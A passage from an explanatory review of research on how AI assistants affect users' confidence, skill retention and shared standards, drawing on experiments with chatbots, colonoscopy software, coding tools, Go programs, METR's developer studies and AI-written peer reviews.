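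The AI was unreliable, and Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this means people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on what people had reason to believe about it. If a participant expected it to be right about three-quarters of the time and copied its answers, she should have been about 75% confident in them. Her only mistake would have been her estimate of the AI's reliability.

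The design also can't show what happens when a tool is usually right. If an assistant were right on 90% of questions, someone who stopped saying "I don't know" and copied it would usually be better off. The danger would remain for the other 10% if they answered those just as readily. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested this. They also used only small sums of money and questions about films, and didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked elsewhere.

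### Right and wrong advice compared

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both good and bad advice. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

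In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it would answer correctly and 31.5% of those it would answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. Confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of puzzles with wrong advice rose. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, about 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence was about 12 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26. Overconfidence was much greater in the film experiment, where the advice was almost never right.

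Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer *cognitive surrender*, as distinct from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

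The researchers count every case in the 73.2% as surrender, which is probably too many. People often reach the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves, so some participants may have already thought the ball cost 10 cents and taken the chatbot's reply as confirmation. Others may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups.

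People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so. In the second experiment alone, though, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot once they had consulted it.

### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave stress that cognitive surrender isn't always irrational, since deferring to a system that performs better can be the best policy. In their second experiment, people had 30 seconds per puzzle and got 32.6% right when they had to work alone. People who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was set to give the right answer and 12.1% when it was set to give the wrong one.

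Anyone who sensibly trusts a good adviser will do worse on questions where an experimenter secretly makes the adviser wrong, so people don't necessarily judge badly when their accuracy rises and falls with the AI's. A better measure is how well they distinguish good advice from bad. In the first experiment, people were 13 percentage points more likely to follow right answers than wrong ones, which suggests a limited ability to tell them apart.

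### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and their accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice was 45.5%, compared with 30.7%.

But money and feedback helped people just as much without the chatbot. On the one puzzle each participant had to solve alone, they raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice therefore left people about 12 points below their unaided accuracy in the control group and 19 points below it with money and feedback. Money and feedback reduced the total number of mistakes, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice.

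Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback only together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. The film experiments suggest that money alone has some effect, since people with AI gave more correct answers when they could earn or lose 10 cents. The analyst's manager could also reward accuracy, but couldn't give feedback as quickly.

In this experiment, people also rated their confidence after each puzzle, before learning whether they were right. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

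### Better scores without better self-assessment

*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, by Fernandes and colleagues, gives the clearest case of AI improving people's performance but not their ability to judge it. Its two experiments, with 246 and 452 people, used logic problems from the US law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, AI raised scores by about 3 points above a normative baseline, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology.

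On many tests, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. When people used AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared. That makes overconfidence harder to spot, because a manager can no longer assume that her most capable analysts are also the best judges of their own work.

People often overestimate their scores on logic tests without AI too, so AI didn't cause the whole 4-point error. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant effect of AI on self-assessment in an experiment with 704 people. On a six-point final test, people who had used AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.53 points, compared with 0.93 points for people who hadn't. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. The two results may be compatible, because Fernandes and colleagues asked people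 how well they had done while using AI, whereas participants in the 2026 experiment predicted how they would do on the final test.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in oneself

The analyst could become surer that later start times raise marks without becoming any surer that she is good at reading studies. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured people's confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in an AI system. In the second of their two experiments, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and about half, chosen at random, saw an AI's plan for the second and third events. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information.

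Seeing the AI's plans raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues report that it also raised people's self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. After adjusting for initial self-confidence, the researchers found no difference in average self-confidence between the groups. The advice seems to have raised self-confidence in people who started out unsure of themselves and slightly lowered it in those who started out sure, but this pattern only just reached statistical significance.

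Any change in self-confidence was also brief. Before the fourth event, which everybody planned alone, people who had seen the AI's plans were no more confident in themselves than people who hadn't.

The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who saw the plan included 18% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Yet their plans were more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a reference plan, compared with 43.5% for those who worked alone. An assistant's summary could likewise give the analyst more to report in her briefing while making her less likely to think of a study it had left out.

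A survey of 1,923 working adults seems to suggest the opposite. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* (2026), Baldeo asked people about using AI for tasks such as prioritising competing projects. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that people who accepted the AI's suggestions with few changes had less confidence in their independent reasoning than those who changed the suggestions more.

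This doesn't contradict the experiments, because the questions were different. Someone can be 76% sure of an answer because an AI gave it and still doubt that they could have found it themselves.

| Study | What people judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | Each answer | Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with AI |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Their answers overall | Confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0% with AI |
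| Fernandes and colleagues, first experiment | Their score with AI | About 4 points too high |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second experiment | Their ability to plan a later event alone | No effect of earlier AI advice |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Their score on a final test | No significant effect of AI |
| Baldeo | Their independent reasoning | Less confidence among people who changed AI suggestions less |

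Baldeo's survey also can't show that relying on AI lowers confidence, since people who already doubt their reasoning may be more reluctant to change what an AI suggests. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first experiment, in which 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plans. People with less confidence in their own planning asked for advice more often and followed it more closely. Baldeo recruited participants through LinkedIn, online forums and professional networks, and relied on what they reported about themselves. Baldeo's company, ID Quotient Advisory Group, publicised the paper, which gives the author a commercial interest in the subject.

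AI can raise people's confidence in themselves even when it hasn't helped them. *Does artificial intelligence cause artificial confidence?* (2026) reports that people who saw jokes, stories, poems or pictures became more confident in their own creative abilities if they believed that an AI, rather than another person, had made the work. The researchers attribute this to social comparison, in which people judge their own ability against that of others.

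The two kinds of confidence affect different decisions. The analyst's confidence in the assistant's verdict affects whether she puts it in her briefing, and her confidence in herself affects whether she overrules it. If she is sure of the verdict but unsure of herself, she will probably accept it even when her own reading of the studies suggests it is wrong.

### Why confidence rises

Ordinary trust could explain much of this. People who believe an AI is usually right should be confident in its answers, and if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they will be equally confident in both. Two findings support this explanation. Shaw and Nave found a link between trust in AI and following bad advice, and in the puzzle experiment, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. But researchers have suggested several other mechanisms, and the evidence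 for them varies.

Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read explanations of AI answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which ones were right. The experiment directly tested the effect of length, but not of fluency in general.

Koch also summarises a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. Colombatto and colleagues found no lasting effect on self-confidence, perhaps because their participants saw written plans rather than repeated statements of how sure the AI was.

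**Fewer signals of difficulty.** People tend to slow down and check when a question feels hard. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how an instant, fluent answer could remove that feeling, so that people accept the answer without checking, especially if they are new to a subject. This would explain why people in the film experiments stopped saying "I don't know", but those experiments didn't measure how hard the questions felt. Marcoccia and colleagues say they can't distinguish this explanation from trust, or from a sense that answering is easier when an answer is already on the screen. Researchers could test the explanation by showing people the same wrong answers in halting prose.

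**Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own.** Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Psychologists link this to *transactive memory*, the way couples and teams divide up what they remember and rely on one another for the rest. People may lose track of which knowledge is their own. The evidence that this happens with AI assistants is weaker. The film experiments measured confidence in answers, which could rise even if people knew the knowledge wasn't theirs. Colombatto and colleagues' participants didn't feel more confident before planning the last event alone, as they should have if they had mistaken the AI's planning skill for their own. Two plans may have been too few to produce the effect.

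These explanations suggest different remedies. If the analyst is overconfident because she overestimates how often the assistant is right, seeing an accurate record of its results on similar questions should correct her overconfidence. If the assistant's prose makes a hard question feel easy, she could know that record and still fail to notice when she ought to say "I don't know".

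## What happens to a user's skill in judging

The analyst can recover from being too sure of one answer if she still knows how to read the studies. But after a year of accepting the assistant's summaries, she may be worse at reading studies. Losing an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task is called *deskilling*.

Her manager could mistake two other effects for lost skill. A colleague who has used the assistant since her first week may never have learned to read studies. Another may still be able to read them as well as ever but skim because the assistant has usually done the work. More practice might restore a lost skill, but it would do little for someone who has the skill and isn't trying.

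To tell these effects apart, researchers need the right comparison and an *unaided baseline*, a record of how well people do the same task without the tool.

| Effect | Comparison that would show it | If people then had a strong reason to try |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Experienced people tested without the tool before and after a period of using it, alongside similar people who never used it | They would still do worse until they had practised |
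| Never acquiring it | Beginners assigned at random to learn with or without the tool, then tested without it | They would still do worse until they had learned |
| Making less effort | People known to have the skill, tested without the tool, some of them paid for right answers | They would recover at once |

Most studies make only one of these comparisons, and few pay people for being right.

### Colonoscopies without AI

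During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still has to look for any growths it misses. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without the software is therefore less able to catch the ones it misses.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 39 more of the later patients.

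The researchers didn't assign anyone at random, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the doctors had the software on some days and not on others. If clinics tended to book higher-risk patients on days with AI, the rate on the other days would drop even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. Adjusting for measured differences didn't remove the effect, but it can't rule out unmeasured ones.

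Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if three months of part-time help from AI had eroded their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, and these are mostly matters of effort.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform once the software is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure that doesn't need laboratory results.

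| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the software is gone. A temporary decline would also fit reduced effort better than a lost skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

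The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the 17 months that passed, on average, between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

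In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a clearer case of forgetting, among accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo. Losing a skill is much more plausible over a decade than over three months.

### Learning with an assistant

Beginners who rely on AI may fail to develop skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing all the code they needed. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

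Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. During the tasks, people without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while people with AI ran into a median of one. Shen and Tamkin think this practice taught the group without AI to find errors, the skill they would need to supervise code written by an AI.

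Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or fix their errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been better programmers. The AI group rated their own learning lower, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

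School students in a larger experiment were less perceptive. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised as usual, some used an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a version designed to give hints but not the answer.

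*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the unrestricted chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor. It also reports that on a later exam without AI, compared with students who had never had AI, those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students with AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

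These percentages are relative. If a student working alone would have solved 40 of 100 practice problems, the same gains would mean about 59 with the chatbot and 91 with the tutor. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that both tools had taught a lot of mathematics. The tutor avoided the harm, but the large gain students made with it in practice didn't carry over to the exam either.

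*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes using AI to replace practice from using it to support practice, for example by asking for hints. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT was released, users gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain, for each additional standard deviation of these signs. Among users who were also on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and not significant.

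Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds for these contests let through people who had used AI to support their practice. But Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and solving a problem on the first attempt can also reflect skill.

### Giving up sooner

People's effort can fall within minutes of using an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading questions. Randomly chosen participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 for most of the problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone tried the same three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

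| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, never had AI | Solved alone, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

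Skipping problems accounts for only part of the gap. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for those who had not.

Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so this isn't deskilling in the usual sense. People without AI had just practised on eleven problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People with AI may have missed that practice, tried less hard, or both. They were paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to persist. Repeating the test with payment for right answers, and again a day later, would help show which explanation is correct.

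Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also think people who don't work alone never find out what they can do. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. As in the Trio experiment, people chose how to use the assistant.

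A widely reported 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers collected more than 900 examples of AI use at work from 319 people and asked how much critical thinking they had done. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. The survey relied on people's memories of their own thinking and didn't test their skills, so the headline of Al-Sibai (2025), *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, overstates the finding. Someone who checks less when a tool is reliable may also be behaving sensibly.

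The survey's researchers did warn about losing skill, drawing on an older argument about automation. If machines handle the routine cases and leave people the exceptions, people lose the practice that would have prepared them for the exceptions. The colonoscopy and Trio studies test this better than the survey does.

### People who kept what they learned

Other workers seem to have learned from AI. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant that suggested replies helped them resolve 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Yao notes that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it. They may have picked up the habits of stronger colleagues from its suggestions.

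Tsipursky points out that this was one kind of work at one firm, and that outages provide weaker evidence than a randomised test of retained skill. The result may differ from that for the mathematics students because an agent edits a suggestion, sees how the customer responds and soon gets another case, whereas a student can copy a solution and move on. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. Handling chats quickly is also a different skill from spotting a bad suggestion.

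In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026), 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms worked with or without AI. On a later task without AI, those who had used it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, according to the newsletter The Signal. But Yao reports that only senior lawyers outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and their work was more often either good or poor. AI may have helped some of them learn faster while replacing practice that others needed, and a firm that looked only at averages would overlook any who missed that practice.

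Using AI from the start of a project may harm understanding less than people fear. In an experiment with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, described by Midwest Frontier AI, one group used AI from the start and the other only for final editing. TaxProf Blog reports that starting with AI did not harm later understanding of the material, though it tended to improve weak first drafts and make the best ones worse.

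### What Go players had

The best evidence that people can learn from a superior AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and other very strong programs soon followed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves changed little until 2016, then rose sharply.

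The researchers measured the quality of moves with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after KataGo's best move. A move that left the chance of winning just as high scored 100, and one that left it 5 percentage points lower scored 95. After 2016, the average score rose by about 0.6 points for most moves. It rose by about 1.1 points for the move in each game that first departed from every game on record, and players made these departures earlier than before.

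Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, but the results suggest that they also learned something they could apply to new positions. Move quality rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a second study, of nearly 750,000 moves, that also found better decisions.

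Agreement with Go programs is much better evidence of skill than agreement with an untested assistant, because Go programs had already beaten the best players under rules everyone accepts. Without that record, using KataGo to score players who may have trained with similar programs would seem as circular as grading the analyst by how often she agrees with the assistant. Win rates couldn't replace KataGo, because every game between two professionals has one winner and one loser however good they both are.

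Go players had other advantages. A professional who picks up a bad idea from a program will lose games with it, and can use the program to find where those games turned against her. She also has to choose her own moves in competition. The same is true of chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao observes that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think.

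The analyst has none of this by default. If the assistant teaches her to treat a weak study as a strong one, she won't see any loss as a result. She may become faster and more fluent at repeating the mistake, and the assistant will tend to agree with her.

### Does judging a task require being able to do it?

People can often check a result they couldn't have produced themselves. The car owner in Nguyen's example can tell whether the engine starts, and someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers.

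Checking a summary of research takes many of the same skills as writing one. To find out whether the AI assistant left out an important study, an analyst has to search the literature herself. To find out whether it gave too much weight to a study of school start times, she has to notice, for example, that the schools that started later also hired more teachers. She could check the quotations and arithmetic without these skills, but the summary could pass both checks and still be wrong.

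Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction in programming. They expect that remembering how to write each command will matter less as AI writes more code, while understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors will still matter. Yet in their experiment, the people who got better at finding errors improved by writing code and getting stuck. So people may still learn to judge work by practicing a skill they no longer need for its own sake. That is a reason for beginners to do the task themselves for a while, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers must keep writing everything by hand.

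Few studies directly test whether people's skill at judging work rises and falls with their skill at producing it. The closest result so far is from AI models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge was worse at recognising a repaired answer when it couldn't have made the repair itself. The registration for *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes a trial in which lawyers both write and critique drafts. This design could show whether the two skills are linked in people.

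People can still have the skill to do a task but not use it well enough when the AI is wrong. In a 2021 study that Yao cites, both experienced radiologists and novices made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Tsipursky reports that in an experiment with 758 consultants, those using AI were 19% less likely to solve a problem that the researchers had chosen because the AI was bad at it.

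### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few adults do long division by hand, and GPS has made many of them worse at finding their way. Division of labour depends on people going without some skills, since nobody in Hardwig's 99-author physics experiment could do every part of it. If the assistant is always available, a test without it measures performance in a situation that may never arise, and people could use the time it takes to maintain the old skill for something more useful. On this view, the mathematics students' lower exam scores matter about as much as adults' scores on a long-division test without a calculator.

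Liu and colleagues reply that fractions are a step towards algebra, so a child who has a machine do them may be unable to learn algebra later. This argument is convincing about children, but less so about an analyst who learned to read studies years ago.

Yao argues that losing routine skills looks harmless only while the tool is both always available and reliable. A calculator comes close, since it does one kind of task, almost never makes a mistake, and will give the same answer next year. An AI assistant can be available and still be wrong. It may be excellent on one question and poor on the next, and an update can change which questions it answers well, so someone has to notice its mistakes.

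Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 summaries a year, of which 100 are wrong, and the analyst catches 60% of the errors. She corrects 60 summaries and misses 40. Over time her skill declines until she catches only 20%. Meanwhile an update makes the assistant worse on her questions, and 200 summaries a year are wrong. She now corrects 40 and misses 160. Her manager sees corrections fall from 60 to 40 and concludes that the assistant has improved, although it makes twice as many errors and she misses four times as many.

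Letting the skill decline can also make sense by the same arithmetic. If the update had instead cut the errors to 20, the analyst would miss only 16 of them even with her weaker skills, compared with 40 when her skills were strong and the assistant was worse. Keeping her skills strong would let her catch another eight errors a year, which might not be worth many hours of practice. But the office would need to know that the assistant had improved, and it can't learn that from the falling number of corrections.

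Division of labour could solve this problem if someone else kept the skill. A patient doesn't need to read her own scans if a radiologist can, and the analyst could rely on a specialist who still reads the studies. This arrangement fails when the specialist relies on the same assistant, or when no one trains her successor. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who built their judgement before it existed, while firms hire fewer of the junior workers who would replace them.

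The analyst can probably let the assistant format her references and convert test scores to a common scale, since a colleague or another program could easily catch a mistake. She has more reason to keep practising judging whether a study supports a claim, because her colleagues may not notice if she gets worse at it.

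## How a community loses its comparison with unaided work

If the analyst gets worse at reading studies, her office could find out by comparing her briefings with those of people who don't use the assistant. Once nearly everyone uses it, the office may have nobody to compare her with. Researchers who study software developers are already starting to have this problem.

### Two studies of software developers

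*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an early 2025 test of whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

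The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Someone who would have needed 100 minutes without AI took about 119, but believed it had taken about 80. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

Those tools are now very old, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current ones. But nobody would have discovered the mistake if developers hadn't done some of the tasks without AI.

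In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably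 made developers less willing to do tasks without AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 50 minutes on 40 of them and 5 minutes on the other 60, so the average saving is 23%. If she keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 11%. Now suppose AI improves, so that it saves 50 minutes on 60 tasks and 5 minutes on the other 40, and she keeps out 55 of those 60. The measured saving falls to 10%, even though the true saving has risen to 32%.

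METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its new estimates are probably too low. That seems likely, but METR bases this view partly on conversations with participants, and the first study found that developers' own estimates could be badly wrong. METR acknowledges that very high self-reported speedups may be unreliable for this reason.

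Paying people enough to submit every task would fix only part of the problem, because developers who have relied on AI for a year may have become slower without it. Suppose a developer used to need 100 minutes for a task and now needs 120 alone or 90 with AI. A perfect experiment would show that AI cuts her time by 25%, although she takes only 10% less time than she did before she started using it. The 25% would be correct for her work today, but it would overstate how much she has gained since adopting AI.

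METR proposes several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

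The other proposals are to study records of ordinary work, design better questionnaires and test what AI agents can do by themselves. All three could be useful, but none includes a group of people randomly assigned to work without AI.

### How standards change without a decision

METR could at least measure time in minutes, but the analyst's office has to judge whether a briefing is good, and its standard can change as people get used to the assistant's work.

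*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) gives an early example. Nine programmers graded a language model's attempts to list the people, companies and other things mentioned in tweets. Two of them at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more of the model's answers, they wanted to pass lists that were mostly proper nouns.

The study calls such changes *criteria drift*. Five of the nine programmers reinterpreted their criteria to fit the model's behaviour and wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but had to grade answers to work out their criteria. Teachers do something similar when they adjust a marking scheme after seeing their students' mistakes.

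*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who graded AI answers over three rounds tended to prefer dense answers with many references, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. Their judgements also shifted between rounds.

Researchers can have people grade the same item twice to find out whether the work or the graders have changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and any change in a control idea's rating between waves showed how far the raters' standards had moved. Suppose the average rating of AI-generated ideas rises from 5.0 to 5.6, but the control idea's rating rises from 5.0 to 5.4. Better ideas would then account for only 0.2 points of the 0.6-point rise.

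Using AI models as graders doesn't keep standards fixed either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of "meta-evaluation drift", in which models grade other models' grading and come to agree more with one another and less with human judgement. If they all rate fluent answers above accurate ones, each extra layer of grading can strengthen that bias.

Staff turnover can make a change in standards permanent. Suppose the analyst used to insist that a summary give the sample size of every study, but now accepts summaries that give most of them. She may remember her old rule, but a colleague who joins next year will learn what a good briefing looks like from recent ones, which the assistant helped to write, and may never hear of the rule. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a related model by the economist Ide, in which firms automate entry-level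 tasks and novices miss the unwritten knowledge they would have picked up from experts.

### When reviewers use the same tools as authors

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before publication, and their judgements help set the standards of a field. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, estimated how many reviews AI now writes. They trained a detector to distinguish 2021 reviews from AI-written imitations, then applied it to later reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the journal *Nature Communications*.

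| Year | Classed as AI-generated, ICLR | Classed as AI-generated, *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

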